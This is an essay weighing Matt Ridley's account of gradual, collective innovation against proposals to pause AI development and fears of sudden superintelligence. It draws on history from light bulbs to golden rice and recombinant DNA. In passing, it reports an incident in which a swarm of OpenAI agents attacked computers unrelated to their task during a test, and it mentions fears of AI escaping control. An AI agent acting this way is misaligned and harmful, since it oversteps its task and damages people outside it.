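# Matt Ridley's "How Innovation Works" and the case against AI pauses and sudden superintelligence

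## What the book says about how innovation happens

*How Innovation Works* is a 2020 book by the British science writer Matt Ridley about where new technologies come from and why some places and periods produce more of them than others. Ridley argues that technology grows gradually out of the work of many people, that nobody can plan it, and that governments mostly hinder it. He gives artificial intelligence only a few pages, but his general argument bears on a dispute about AI policy. Some people want to halt the development of the most powerful systems, and some fear that one such system will suddenly escape human control. If Ridley is right, both the proposed halt and the fear look doubtful.

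Ridley earned a degree in zoology at Oxford, worked for some years at *The Economist*, and has written books on evolution and genetics as well as *The Rational Optimist*, a defence of economic progress. From 2013 to 2021 he sat in the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the British Parliament, where he served on the select committee on artificial intelligence. His background in zoology shows in how he describes machines. In a lecture at Oxford on *How Innovation Works*, Ridley (2020) described each aeroplane as an altered copy of an earlier one, with bad designs dropping out, and compared the process to natural selection.

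The book has seven chapters of short histories, from farming to AI, followed by five chapters of lessons, according to Calum Chace's review, also titled *How Innovation Works*. Ridley explained on the podcast Beauty at Work, in *The Evolution of Beauty and the Beauty of Innovation with Matt Ridley*, that each chapter of histories holds five or ten cases, some of them failures, and that the same lessons kept recurring. In a 2020 interview for the Hoover Institution, *How Innovation Works, with Matt Ridley*, he admitted that stories about people fit awkwardly with his theme that individuals are dispensable.

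A more serious weakness of the method is that Ridley picked the cases and left out some large ones, including the textile industry. A pattern that recurs across his cases is a good hypothesis, but he does not count the technologies that don't fit it, so readers cannot tell how often it fails.

### The general claims

Ridley distinguishes invention, the first working version of a new device or idea, from innovation, the longer job of developing it until it is "sufficiently practical, affordable, reliable and ubiquitous to be worth using" (quoted in The New Atlantis' *Promoting the Useful Arts*). One of his examples is synthetic fertiliser. Shortly before the First World War, the German chemist Fritz Haber used high pressure and a catalyst to make a small amount of ammonia from the nitrogen in air. Carl Bosch, an engineer at the chemical company BASF, then spent years building vessels that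 could withstand the heat and pressure without exploding. Ridley thinks Bosch's part took far more ingenuity. He says container shipping, which drastically cut the cost of moving goods from the 1960s, involved no new invention.

Most of this work happens in small steps. Econlib's *Part 7 of a #ReadWithMe series on Matt Ridley’s How Innovation Works* quotes the chapter on the computer, where Ridley writes that sudden breakthroughs become harder to find the more closely one examines the history. At Oxford he showed a chart of how many calculations per second a thousand dollars would buy. The line climbs for more than a century without a sudden jump, even where transistors replaced vacuum tubes, because the last tubes were almost as good as the first transistors. Gordon Moore noticed in the 1960s that chips were improving at a regular rate, but nobody could use that knowledge to skip ahead because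 engineers needed each generation of chips to make the next.

Ridley accepts that gradual innovation can have fast effects. In the same lecture he showed two photographs of Fifth Avenue in New York on Easter morning. The one from 1900 has a single car among the horse-drawn carriages, and the one from 1913 has no horses. He argues that slow improvement comes before such an upheaval and continues after it.

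Innovation also comes from combining existing ideas. Ridley's favourite example is the pill camera, a swallowable device that photographs the gut, which began with a conversation over a garden fence between a gastroenterologist and a designer of guided missiles. Because the ideas come from different people, the work is nearly always collective. On The Jim Rutt Show, Ridley described trying to find out who first thought of putting chlorine in drinking water. He traced the idea from a New Jersey water company back to a typhoid outbreak in Lincoln, then to London, then to India, and finally to the chloride of lime that people spread on London's streets during nineteenth-century cholera outbreaks. Several people often reach the same invention independently at about the same time. Ridley's standard example is the light bulb, and he infers from this pattern that a technology will appear once its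 ingredients exist.

### Langley and the Wright brothers

The aeroplane brings several of these claims together. Samuel Langley was an astronomer and the head of the Smithsonian Institution, with a large grant from the US government to build a flying machine. As Ridley tells it, Langley thought he already knew how to do it, worked in secret and consulted nobody. In 1903 he launched the machine from the roof of a houseboat on the Potomac River with a pilot aboard. It went about twenty yards and fell in the water. That December Orville and Wilbur Wright, two bicycle mechanics from Ohio without a degree between them, flew from a beach in North Carolina. (Ridley gives the gap as ten days in the Oxford lecture and as eight weeks on Beauty at Work. Langley made two attempts, one in October and one in December.)

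The Wrights began by learning what they could from other experimenters. They corresponded with people around the world who worked on gliders, kites and wind tunnels, and above all with Octave Chanute in Chicago, who kept in touch with nearly everyone interested in flight. They also drew on the work of Lawrence Hargrave, an Australian who had developed the box kite. Then they spent about four years testing gliders. These tests taught them how to turn left and right in the air, a problem they could solve without an engine. They fitted a small motor only after that.

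The story fits Ridley's thesis very well, but it supports some parts of it better than others. Langley and the Wrights differed in who paid, how openly they worked, and how much they tested before trying powered flight, so this one comparison can't establish which difference decided the result. The Wrights' glider tests are the most likely explanation, because they solved the problem of control, and that lesson is more about trial and error than about government money. The Wrights also didn't stay open. Ridley himself names them, with Samuel Morse and Guglielmo Marconi, among the inventors who let patent lawsuits take up their later years.

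### Freedom, and the awkward case of China

Ridley's main political conclusion is that innovation, because it needs trial and error, depends on freedom "to exchange, experiment, imagine, invest and fail", as Chace quotes him. He argues that large, centrally run empires such as Ming China innovated little, while clusters of self-governing cities did well. In a chapter on resistance to new technology, from coffee to genetically modified crops, he blames established firms, nervous rulers and campaigners.

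Modern China is hard to reconcile with Ridley's claim that innovation depends on freedom. In the book, he expects China to innovate faster than anywhere else over the coming decades because its entrepreneurs face few petty rules as long as they do not annoy the Communist Party. Chace answers that the party and the state are often closely involved in business, and describes a factory owner in Shenzhen who could borrow freely because the local authority had rezoned some of his land. By the end of 2020, Ridley was telling his Oxford audience that Xi Jinping's government had become economically illiberal and would stifle innovation. His claim risks becoming circular, because it loses most of its content if he can find freedom wherever innovation occurs.

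### Where the claims come from

Ridley had already made this case in a 2015 *Wall Street Journal* essay drawn from his book *The Evolution of Everything*. He wrote that technology advances by an evolutionary progress "which we probably cannot stop—or speed up much either". He called the idea of the United Nations banning software development absurd, since some country would always harbour programmers. But he conceded that governments find it easier to prohibit technologies that need big investments and national regulation. Europe had kept up a near-ban on genetically modified crops for two decades, he wrote, though he saw no hope of stopping such crops worldwide. The essay therefore offers support both for and against the idea that governments could stop AI, which is software but also takes enormous investment at the leading edge.

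In the essay, Ridley cited simultaneous discoveries while arguing that basic science produces few new technologies. Physics Today's *Worth of basic science attacked as a mere myth* objected that he had no evident reason to bring them in. The objection is fair, because the fact that two people found the same thing does not show what led them to it or whether anyone could have steered them elsewhere.

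Three years later he gave the Hayek Memorial Lecture at the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank in London. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that the knowledge a society relies on is scattered among ordinary people, so no central authority can gather it. In the printed version of the lecture, *How Many Light Bulbs Does It Take to Change the World?*, Ridley (2019) applied this to technology: "we cannot predict it and we cannot direct it". The book repeats the lecture's conclusion about the light bulb word for word. The last post in Econlib's series on the book reduces the dispute between Ridley and the planners to whether innovation simply happens, as Ridley holds, or somebody has to direct it, as his opponents hold.

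Ridley ended the lecture by arguing for finding and removing the barriers to innovation. He mainly criticized the precautionary principle, which lets authorities hold back a technology because it might do harm, before anyone has shown that it does. He complained that the European Union's version sets a higher standard for new products than for old ones, so that e-cigarette makers must test for far more chemicals than cigarette makers must. But he still supported safety testing. When someone in the audience asked about drug regulation, he replied that nobody wants another thalidomide (the sedative that caused severe birth defects around 1960) and that companies need to test drugs before people take them.

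The essay and the lecture are in tension. The claim that nobody can stop technology implies that regulators can do it little damage. But if regulators can deprive a continent of a useful crop for twenty years, they can stop technology, at least there and for that long. Ridley's answer is that a ban may hold in one place while the work goes on in others.

### AI in the book

The book discusses AI mainly in a section of about five pages titled "Machines that learn". Ridley's most definite prediction is that for the moment AI will "augment rather than replace people", as automation has done for centuries. He says every generation fears that innovation will destroy jobs, and so far the fear has proved wrong. He cites the fact that the United States has more bank tellers than it had before cash machines. Chace disputes this example, attributing the extra tellers to a deregulation of American banking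 that set off a temporary boom in branches.

Ridley also thought that being able to tell a car where to go and then fall asleep in it was "a fair way off". Chace expected this within years rather than decades, because Waymo was already running a pilot taxi service in which some passengers could do it. Chace was closer, as Waymo now runs driverless taxis for the public in several American cities, including Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles.

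Ridley did better on AI as a whole. He relies on the computer scientist Roy Amara's rule that people overestimate a new technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run. According to Quillette's *How Innovation Works*, he used this rule to judge that people were underestimating AI and overestimating blockchain, the record-keeping technology behind cryptocurrencies. That judgment fits poorly with a hunch from his 2018 lecture, that biotechnology or something else would dominate the next fifty years rather than computers. Most of those years are still to come, but the first eight have not matched his hunch.

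Ridley writes little about machines that outdo people at everything. He mentions without mockery the scientist James Lovelock's idea that robots might take over and humans might transfer their minds to computers. He also imagines robots that do every job at almost no cost, and asks what exactly the problem would be. These passing thoughts do not amount to a case against halting AI research or a forecast of how quickly AI will improve.

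### Two arguments about AI

A *pause*, or moratorium, is an agreed or imposed halt to some kind of research or development, for a fixed time or until certain conditions are met. The best-known proposal for one, an open letter of March 2023, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, for at least six months. If the laboratories refused, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. *Superintelligence* means an AI system far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual work. A *discontinuity* is a jump in a technology's performance far above its past trend. For example, if a machine's speed had doubled every year, a thousandfold rise in one year would be ten years' progress at once.

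The argument against pauses rests on three premises. The first is that a technology appears once its ingredients exist, so if some laboratories stop, others will carry on. The second is that nobody running a pause can know in advance which systems will prove harmful and which useful, because the knowledge is scattered and much of it does not exist yet. The third is that people make technology safe and useful by trying it out, so stopping the trials stops the learning. On this view, a pause fails, does harm, or both. The premises do not depend on each other. Someone who rejects the first may still think a pause too harmful, and a pause that some laboratories ignore might still gain time.

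The argument about superintelligence is based on premises from other parts of the book. If technologies improve in small steps, AI will not go from modest to overwhelming ability overnight, and people will have time to notice and respond. If many people in many places make those improvements, no single system will get far ahead of its rivals. These conclusions are separate, because several laboratories could make the same leap in the same month, and one company's system could pull ahead slowly.

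Ridley has made part of this case about AI himself. On The Jim Rutt Show, he included talk of malicious AI among the scare stories that pressure groups use to slow innovation, which is more a complaint about fear than an argument about pauses. He has since argued directly that AI will consist of many competing systems, not one. He did so on Beauty at Work and in a London talk that the Rational Optimist Society's *Ridley* describes. The claim that superintelligence cannot arrive suddenly is an inference from what he writes about other technologies.

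Ridley does not appear to have commented on the 2023 letter, but other writers argued against it. The letter said that developers should build powerful AI systems only once they are confident that the effects will be good and the risks manageable. Reason (2023) replied that this requires nearly perfect foresight. Bloomberg Opinion's *An AI 'Pause' Would Be a Disaster for Innovation* (2023) accepted that AI carries risks, but said that every worthwhile technology does and that this was no reason to stop. UnHerd (2023) took the letter's worries seriously but doubted that a pause was the solution, because a halt in the West would not stop anyone else.

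## Whether a pause would only move the work elsewhere

One objection to a pause is that a halt in the West would not stop work elsewhere. This rests on Ridley's view that a technology appears once its ingredients exist, no matter who is working on it. If this is true of AI, a pause would mainly change who builds the next system.

### From many inventors to no steering

In his 2015 essay, Ridley argued from simultaneous invention that no single inventor is necessary. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed for a patent on the telephone on the same day, and the thermometer had six separate inventors. If Thomas Edison had died of an electric shock before thinking of the light bulb, Ridley argued, history would have gone much the same way. He then extended the argument to technology as a whole. "Technology will find its inventors, rather than vice versa," he wrote, and there is little anyone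 can do to stop it short of killing half the population. He was more cautious about whether it can be steered: "if there is no stopping technology, perhaps there is no steering it either."

Much of this comes from Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, whose book *What Technology Wants* treats all the world's machinery as a single evolving system. Kelly's own version is more careful. In *Chosen, Inevitable, and Contingent*, a post on his blog The Technium, he separates two meanings of "inevitable". An invention is inevitable in the weak sense if someone will eventually put it together at least once, which is true of almost anything that can exist. To be inevitable in the strong sense, it must also spread widely and persist whatever people choose.

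Kelly's example is the picture phone. An artist sketched one in 1878, the German post office demonstrated working models in 1938, and AT&T put a commercial version into New York phone booths after the 1964 World's Fair. It never had more than about 500 subscribers, and AT&T dropped it after ten years. Writing some 45 years after the fair, Kelly was still unsure whether video calls would catch on. They have since, which fits the inevitability claim, but no one could have used that claim to predict when, and the timing is what matters to someone who wants a pause.

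Kelly also leaves room for steering. He thinks electrification had to come, but that people could choose between alternating and direct current, or between profit-making and non-profit suppliers, and that those choices shaped what followed. "Telephones were inevitable, but the iPhone isn't," he writes. As Collins explains in *Kelly's What Technology Wants*, Kelly wants people to test new technologies and redirect the harmful ones. Ridley's "no steering" therefore goes further than Kelly, the writer he takes it from. Kelly does think bans are pointless. After looking for every large ban of the past thousand years, he concluded in *The Futility of Prohibition*, also on The Technium, that they are "in effect postponements". That counts against trying to abolish AI, but the 2023 letter called for a postponement.

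### What the light bulb shows

Ridley's main example has a precise timeline. On 3 February 1879 Joseph Swan showed 700 people at the Literary and Philosophical Society in Newcastle that he could light the room with an airless glass bulb containing a carbon filament. Edison filed his patent that November, nine months later. In the 2015 essay Ridley says that at least 23 people invented some version of the bulb before Edison. The book has 21, according to the Washington Examiner's review, *Make it new*. Ridley explained the difference in his 2018 lecture: the historian Robert Friedel lists 21 people, and Ridley added two assistants who did half the work. (The 21 include Edison, so the essay's "before Edison" is slightly off.)

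The inventors were spread over almost forty years. Frederick de Moleyns patented his lamp in 1841 and Edison his in 1879. They also did not all work independently. The law professor Mark Lemley writes in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* that Edison found a better filament for a bulb that Sawyer and Man had developed, and that they had built on other people's work. The early lamps burned out quickly, largely because no pump could remove enough of the air. Better pumps came in the 1860s and 1870s, and soon several people had usable bulbs. This fits Ridley's view that an invention has to wait for its ingredients, and it also shows that one missing ingredient can hold up everybody at once.

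Without Edison, the world would probably have had Swan's bulb after a delay of months at most. This example shows that losing one inventor makes little difference, but not what a rule binding all of them would have done, because nobody imposed one. Ridley wrongly infers that all the inventors were dispensable at once from the fact that any one of them was.

A rule against working on an invention can delay it even if some people disobey. Suppose twenty people work separately on an invention, and each would need twenty years on average, with success equally likely at any moment. The first success then comes after one year on average. If one person stops, the average wait grows by about 19 days. If fifteen of the twenty stop, it grows to four years, although five people are still at work. Real inventors are not equally good, and if the five who carry on are the best of the twenty, the delay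 will be much shorter.

The economics blogger José Luis Ricón made the same objection to Ridley's essay on his site Nintil in 2015. He accepted that technology would have advanced without the great inventors, but denied that this makes it unstoppable or gives it a life of its own. He pointed out that rockets developed as they did because the Nazis wanted weapons and the United States and the Soviet Union then raced each other into space. Without the war, engineers might have concentrated on launching civilian satellites cheaply. Rocketry is therefore an example of governments steering a technology.

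Nathan Myhrvold, formerly Microsoft's chief technology officer, criticized both Ridley's evidence and his logic. In an email quoted in the University of Washington's *Where Does Technological Innovation Come From?*, he wrote that Ridley's examples were, as far as he could tell, "either completely wrong or at best, selectively quoted". Myhrvold was disputing Ridley's claim that technology owes little to basic science, and he mainly feared that politicians would use it to cut research budgets. Even if he is right about basic science, that does not change the fact that Edison had rivals.

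The Christian Science Monitor's *The assault on federally supported science* raises a stronger objection to the inevitability claim. It argues that Ridley's list consists largely of mechanical inventions from before the Second World War, after which innovation came to depend much more closely on scientific research. Few of the lone tinkerers who could build a lamp could build a modern chip. But rivalry continued after the war. A Scientific American article critical of Ridley includes the transistor and the internet among the breakthroughs whose famous inventors were only a few steps ahead of their competitors.

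### The argument against central control

Even if a rule could bind everyone, Ridley would expect it to be a bad one because, as Hayek argued, planners know too little. He also thinks experts are hopeless at forecasting technology. In the lecture he quoted Ken Olsen, the founder of a large computer company, who said in 1977 that nobody had any reason to keep a computer at home. Ridley then made a poor guess himself, that electric cars might be another technology governments had backed without success. They accounted for more than a fifth of new cars sold worldwide in 2024. His mistake supports his view that technology is hard to forecast, but not his criticism of the technologies governments choose to back.

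The other half of the argument is that if one government forbids an experiment and another allows it, the world still finds out what happens. Ridley told his audience that agricultural gene editing was rapidly leaving Britain for Canada because the European Court had ruled that it needed heavy regulation. According to the printed summary of the lecture, a global regulatory order "threatens to stop innovation in its tracks".

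That warning undercuts the inevitability claim. In the 2015 essay Ridley wrote that prohibitions eventually end "so long as there is competition", and a worldwide agreement would remove the competition. Stephen Davies, the historian who wrote the commentary printed with the lecture, also doubts that modern innovation was inevitable. He points to several inventive civilisations whose progress suddenly stopped. So the claim holds only if somebody capable remains free to continue, and for AI, that depends on who can build it and what governments agree.

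### The critics of the 2023 letter

Ronald Bailey (2023), the science correspondent of the libertarian magazine *Reason*, made two arguments against the proposed six-month pause in *Elon Musk, Andrew Yang, and Steve Wozniak Propose an A.I. 'Pause'*. He listed failed predictions, both of disaster, such as famines killing hundreds of millions of people in the 1970s, and of progress, such as Moon colonies in the same decade. He argued that because people can't foresee what a technology will do, developers should release weaker systems first and learn from them. He also thought China was unlikely to join a moratorium, and that American and European laboratories were more likely to develop powerful AI safely than laboratories under authoritarian rule.

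Bailey's list shows that people predict badly. But the belief that developers will be able to correct AI's errors as they go is also a prediction. Learning by trial and error works only if people survive the errors, and those who fear superintelligence doubt that they would.

In *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research* (2023), a magazine version of the article, Bailey quoted the economist Robin Hanson, who asked why anyone would design controls for AI before knowing much about how it fails. This was a good argument in 2023, but it has weakened since. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, agrees that a pause made little sense then, because the models were too weak for anyone to learn much about the danger from them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he compares trying to do so to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thinks people can learn a lot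 from the models, partly because of an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents, programs that act on their own, attacked computers unrelated to their task. He believes that slowing down for even a year or two, and using the time to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, could greatly reduce the risk.

Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, preferred to rely on existing law. He and two co-authors pointed to civil rights law, consumer protection and agencies' power to recall defective products in an April 2023 post on the blog Technology Liberation Front. They wrote that courts and regulators could develop further tools as "actual, rather than anticipated, problems arise". This is a reasonable way to handle a biased hiring program, but it helps less with a system that does its damage before its release, as OpenAI's agents did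 during a test.

Thierer also quoted Bloomberg's editors, who doubted that a six-month pause would slow AI much but feared that it would grow into a general opposition to progress. Some opponents fear instead that a pause would slow AI too much. On LessWrong, a forum with many posts about AI risk, wolajacy's *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (2026) argues that AI's rapid progress depends on a surge of investment and that investors are easily scared off, so a pause would probably bring a long slump that would be hard to reverse. This argument contradicts the claim that a pause would be futile.

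### The call to stop together

Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour member of the House of Lords, argued for a ban in his early 2026 article *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*. He supports a demand that AI researchers, Nobel laureates, politicians and religious leaders made in late 2025 to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. The ban would be narrower than the pause proposed in the 2023 letter, since it would leave other AI alone, but it could last much longer because it has no end date.

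Hunt accepts that no company will stop by itself, because each one speeds ahead when its competitors do. He argues that governments should therefore act together, and mentions that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he would support a pause if other companies and countries joined in. He adds that governments have agreed before on nuclear and chemical weapons, and that no country wants to lose control of its own military systems.

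This answers the claim that pauses are futile in principle, but it is weaker on whether governments would sign. A government may be confident that it will keep control of its own systems, or may fear a rival's superintelligence more than an accident with its own. It would also need some way to check that the others had stopped. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to slow AI deliberately. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

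### How far AI resembles the light bulb

Ridley could add many recent AI cases to his list. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced, two days apart, that experimental models had reached gold-medal scores on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, about four months after OpenAI first showed one of its own. R1 was an open-weight model, so anyone with suitable hardware could download and run it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If one of these companies closed tomorrow, AI progress would suffer about as little as electric lighting would have without Edison.

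Yet some followers depend on the leaders' work. Developers read each other's papers, and some train their models on the answers of a stronger one, a method called distillation. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, suspects that Chinese companies have begun to fall behind because Anthropic and OpenAI made distillation harder. If so, a pause by the leaders would slow the followers as well. In his 2015 essay, Ridley cites the economist Edwin Mansfield, who studied 48 products in New England in the 1970s and found that copying one took 70% as long as inventing it. By that rough measure, followers with nobody to copy would need about 40% more time. Chemicals and machine tools may be a poor guide to AI, but the time by which followers trail the leaders understates how long they would take to make the same advances alone.

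The larger difference is in the materials and equipment required. Swan needed glass, carbon and a good pump. A company training a leading AI model needs at least tens of thousands of specialised chips, in data centres that can draw as much electricity as a city. Few companies can pay for that. Nvidia designs most of the chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest circuits. Frontier AI is software, but it depends on very large physical infrastructure. In 2018 Ridley told a questioner that digital innovation had flourished because it was "permissionless", in the investor Peter Thiel's phrase, while governments had put their barriers around physical things.

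A pause could therefore work by restricting an ingredient, as the lack of a good pump once did by accident. Governments would need the cooperation of the few countries that host the chip factories and the largest data centres, but they wouldn't have to find every programmer in the world. The inevitability claim doesn't rule this out, since it applies only once the ingredients are available. But such control would weaken over time, because researchers keep finding ways to reach a given level of ability with less computing power. A limit set on today's largest data centres would catch fewer and fewer dangerous projects unless governments kept lowering it. The limit also wouldn't affect open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

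### Anthropic's six-week delay

In November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the pretraining of its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous body of data, by at least six weeks, until January. This was a small test of what one company can do alone. Anthropic wanted to protect the model better against theft and improve its alignment, and Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks very substantial in such a close race.

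The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disagreed. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that in the group's model the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, an estimate he thinks is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's staff can keep improving their methods during the six weeks and use the improvements when training begins.

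The estimate of 2 to 3 days is good evidence about Anthropic's decision but almost none about an agreement among all the leading developers. It concerns one company that postponed one stage of its work, and the explanation for it doesn't involve rivals taking over that work. A coordinated pause that also halted research, or cut the computing power available for it, would remove the means by which Anthropic makes up the time, and its competitors would stop too.

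Rules that restrict research have larger effects in the same model. Amodei has proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to help build the next one. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculate that the 60-day version would delay superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day version, which Anthropic is trying, by 37 days. Researchers would meanwhile keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both delays are much shorter than the year or two that Amodei hopes to gain.

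Some heads of AI companies have shown some willingness to slow down together. According to Goertzel (2026), in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"*, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI quickly endorsed Amodei's September essay, and Hassabis did so more cautiously, while the White House pushed back. But Amodei still rejects a full halt, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Lifland would pause research as soon as possible, use the time to seek an international agreement, and resume slowly if China refused. He expects making superintelligence safe to take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so if only American companies slowed down, they would lose their lead before the work was done.

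## What resisted and restrained technologies show

*How Innovation Works* has a chapter on organised resistance to coffee, genetically modified (GM) crops, weedkiller and the mobile phone. Ridley presents these as cases where resistance did needless harm. They also show how long resistance can last, which matters more for judging an AI pause.

### Coffee, weedkiller and mobile phones

Rulers who distrusted the talk in coffee houses opposed coffee, as did merchants who sold other drinks. In 1511 the authorities closed the coffee houses in Cairo and Mecca, according to ASEE Prism's *Beyond Inspired Flashes*, a review of the book. Charles II ordered England's coffee houses to close in 1675 (Ridley says 1673) and backed down within days. The free-market foundation FEE counts five Swedish bans on coffee imports between 1756 and 1817. The resistance went on for three centuries and many traders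 lost their living, but none of these bans lasted.

Glyphosate is a weedkiller that the American company Monsanto began selling as Roundup in 1974. In 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classed it as probably carcinogenic, the same class as red meat. The agency assesses whether a substance can cause cancer, not how likely it is to do so at the doses people encounter. Regulators in the United States and Europe, who do consider the dose, judged glyphosate unlikely to cause cancer. Campaigners still demanded bans, and lawyers sued on behalf of gardeners and farm workers with cancer. In 2020 Bayer, the German company that had bought Monsanto, agreed to pay about $10 billion to settle most of the claims. Farmers can still use glyphosate, and the European Union renewed its approval of the weedkiller in 2017 and again, for ten years, in 2023.

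A regulator and a company with an older product to protect both resisted mobile phones. In 1947, engineers at Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, described a cellular network that would divide a city into small cells so that callers in different cells could use the same radio frequencies. The Federal Communications Commission gave the frequencies to television instead, and Motorola, which dominated the market for two-way radios, lobbied against AT&T's plans. Americans got their first commercial cellular service in 1983, four years after Tokyo. The economist Jeffrey Rohlfs and two co-authors estimated in 1991 that the delay had cost the United States at least $86 billion. But the regulator can't have caused the whole 36-year wait, because the networks needed cheap microprocessors to hand calls from one cell to the next, and those arrived only in the 1970s.

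According to the Rational Optimist Society, Ridley said in his 2026 London talk that AI meets the fiercest opposition in health, government and education, where it threatens settled institutions, rather than where it threatens the most jobs. Robots that weld cars, for example, don't draw protests. In the reporter's paraphrase, the opponents are defending "status rather than salary". That may be true of an official who decides on permits, but it isn't true of Motorola, which was protecting its sales, or of the AI company employees who asked for the means to slow down their own industry.

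### Golden rice

GM crops are the most serious of the four cases. Greenpeace and other environmental groups campaigned against them, and the European Union approved no new ones from 1998 to 2004. Since 2015, each member country has been able to ban its farmers from growing them. EU farmers grow only one GM crop commercially, an insect-resistant maize, nearly all of it in Spain and Portugal. In a 2026 column, Ridley called the split between Europe and the Americas an experiment that the Americas had won, with more productive farms and less pesticide use.

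Ridley's most serious charge concerns golden rice, which is genetically modified to produce beta-carotene in the grain. The body turns beta-carotene into vitamin A, and a lack of vitamin A blinds children and makes measles and diarrhoea deadlier. In *Virology poses a far greater threat to the world than AI* (The Spectator Australia, 2023), Ridley wrote that the rice could have saved half a million lives a year in the 24 years since its invention if Greenpeace had not pushed governments into impossibly tight regulation.

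That would total twelve million lives. Stevens and colleagues (2015) estimated in *Trends and mortality effects of vitamin A deficiency in children* that the deficiency caused about 105,700 child deaths in 2013 across 138 poorer countries. Ridley's annual figure is nearly five times as high. Older estimates were higher, and his number may come from one in *The Lancet*, which was about 600,000 deaths for 2004. Even if that estimate is right, the rice would have had to prevent almost every death, including those of African children who eat little rice.

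The *Golden Rice Delay Dashboard* (2026), the work of one researcher, gives a more careful estimate. It starts with each year's child deaths in eleven countries, takes the share due to vitamin A deficiency, and leaves out children whom vitamin supplements already protect. It then allows for how many farmers would have switched and how much of a child's daily need the rice would have met. It estimates about 106,000 deaths from 2006 to 2024 (range 71,000 to 141,000), three quarters of them in India.

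Even this estimate may be too high. It assumes that a good variety was ready by 2005, but breeders then spent years on a version that yielded poorly. Glenn Davis Stone and Dominic Glover, who study farming in the Philippines, argued in 2016 that such technical problems delayed the rice more than activists did. Resource (2015), the magazine of Wageningen University, reported an independent estimate of similar size by the economist Justus Wesseler, who calculated that India had lost 1.4 million life years in a decade. At the dashboard's rate of 28 years per child's death, that is at most 50,000 deaths. So the delay probably caused tens of thousands of deaths, and perhaps a hundred thousand. Opponents of an AI pause can fairly cite those deaths as a harm of excessive caution, but the total is about a hundredth of Ridley's figure.

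### Stopping a technology in one place or everywhere

ASEE Prism reports that Ridley lists "innovation is inexorable" among the essentials of innovation. Yet he ended his 2018 lecture with the economist William Petty, who complained in 1662 that every new invention has to face attacks from critics and that "not one of a hundred outlives this torture". Ridley added that this is truer today than ever. If critics really stop that many inventions, innovation is easy to prevent.

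Europe's restrictions on GM crops partly support Ridley's reply that bans hold only locally. Farmers elsewhere grow GM crops on more than 200 million hectares, and Europe imports GM soya as animal feed. But the restrictions had effects far outside Europe. In 2002 Zambia refused GM maize as food aid during a hunger crisis, partly to protect its exports to Europe. In 2004 Monsanto shelved a GM wheat meant for North America, largely because farmers there feared losing buyers in Europe and Japan.

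Golden rice is harder for Ridley to explain. No country now grows it commercially, although no treaty forbids it and food regulators in Australia, Canada and the United States have approved it. In July 2021 the Philippines became the first country to allow farmers to grow it, but its Court of Appeals revoked the permit in April 2024, according to the rice institute PhilRice (2024). The Supreme Court was still reviewing that decision in December 2025, according to Manila Bulletin (2025). Bangladesh has left an application undecided since 2017.

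The Philippines allows some GM crops. It has grown GM maize since 2002 and approved a rice with extra iron and zinc in April 2026, according to *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026), an article from ISAAA, a group that promotes biotech crops. But a court there stopped one crop, and because no other country was growing it, the ruling ended its cultivation everywhere.

GM soya and maize had rich customers and several large suppliers, so they spread despite Europe's refusal. Golden rice had poor customers and was backed by a handful of public institutes. AI is more like soya in having many rich customers, but very few companies can build the leading systems.

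### Pauses that ended and bans that lasted

Scientists and governments have also held research back because they feared what it might produce. Two well-known pauses were short. One began in July 1974, when the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different organisms. They worried, for example, about bacteria that carried new genes for toxins. As far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied. In February 1975 researchers met at Asilomar in California and agreed on safety rules, and most of the work resumed. Later experiments tested the danger, for instance by checking whether bacteria carrying a mouse virus's DNA could infect mice. The results were reassuring, and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) relaxed its rules. This counts against the argument that stopping trials stops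 learning, because the scientists used the halt to work out how to run the trials safely.

The other short pause concerned gain-of-function research, experiments that make a virus more transmissible or more dangerous in order to study it. From October 2014 to December 2017 the US government paused funding for such work on influenza and the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, and then replaced the pause with case-by-case review. The pause did not bind other countries, and its coverage of American funding had gaps. In 2016 NIH officials decided that the pause did not cover a grant supporting work on hybrid bat coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology.

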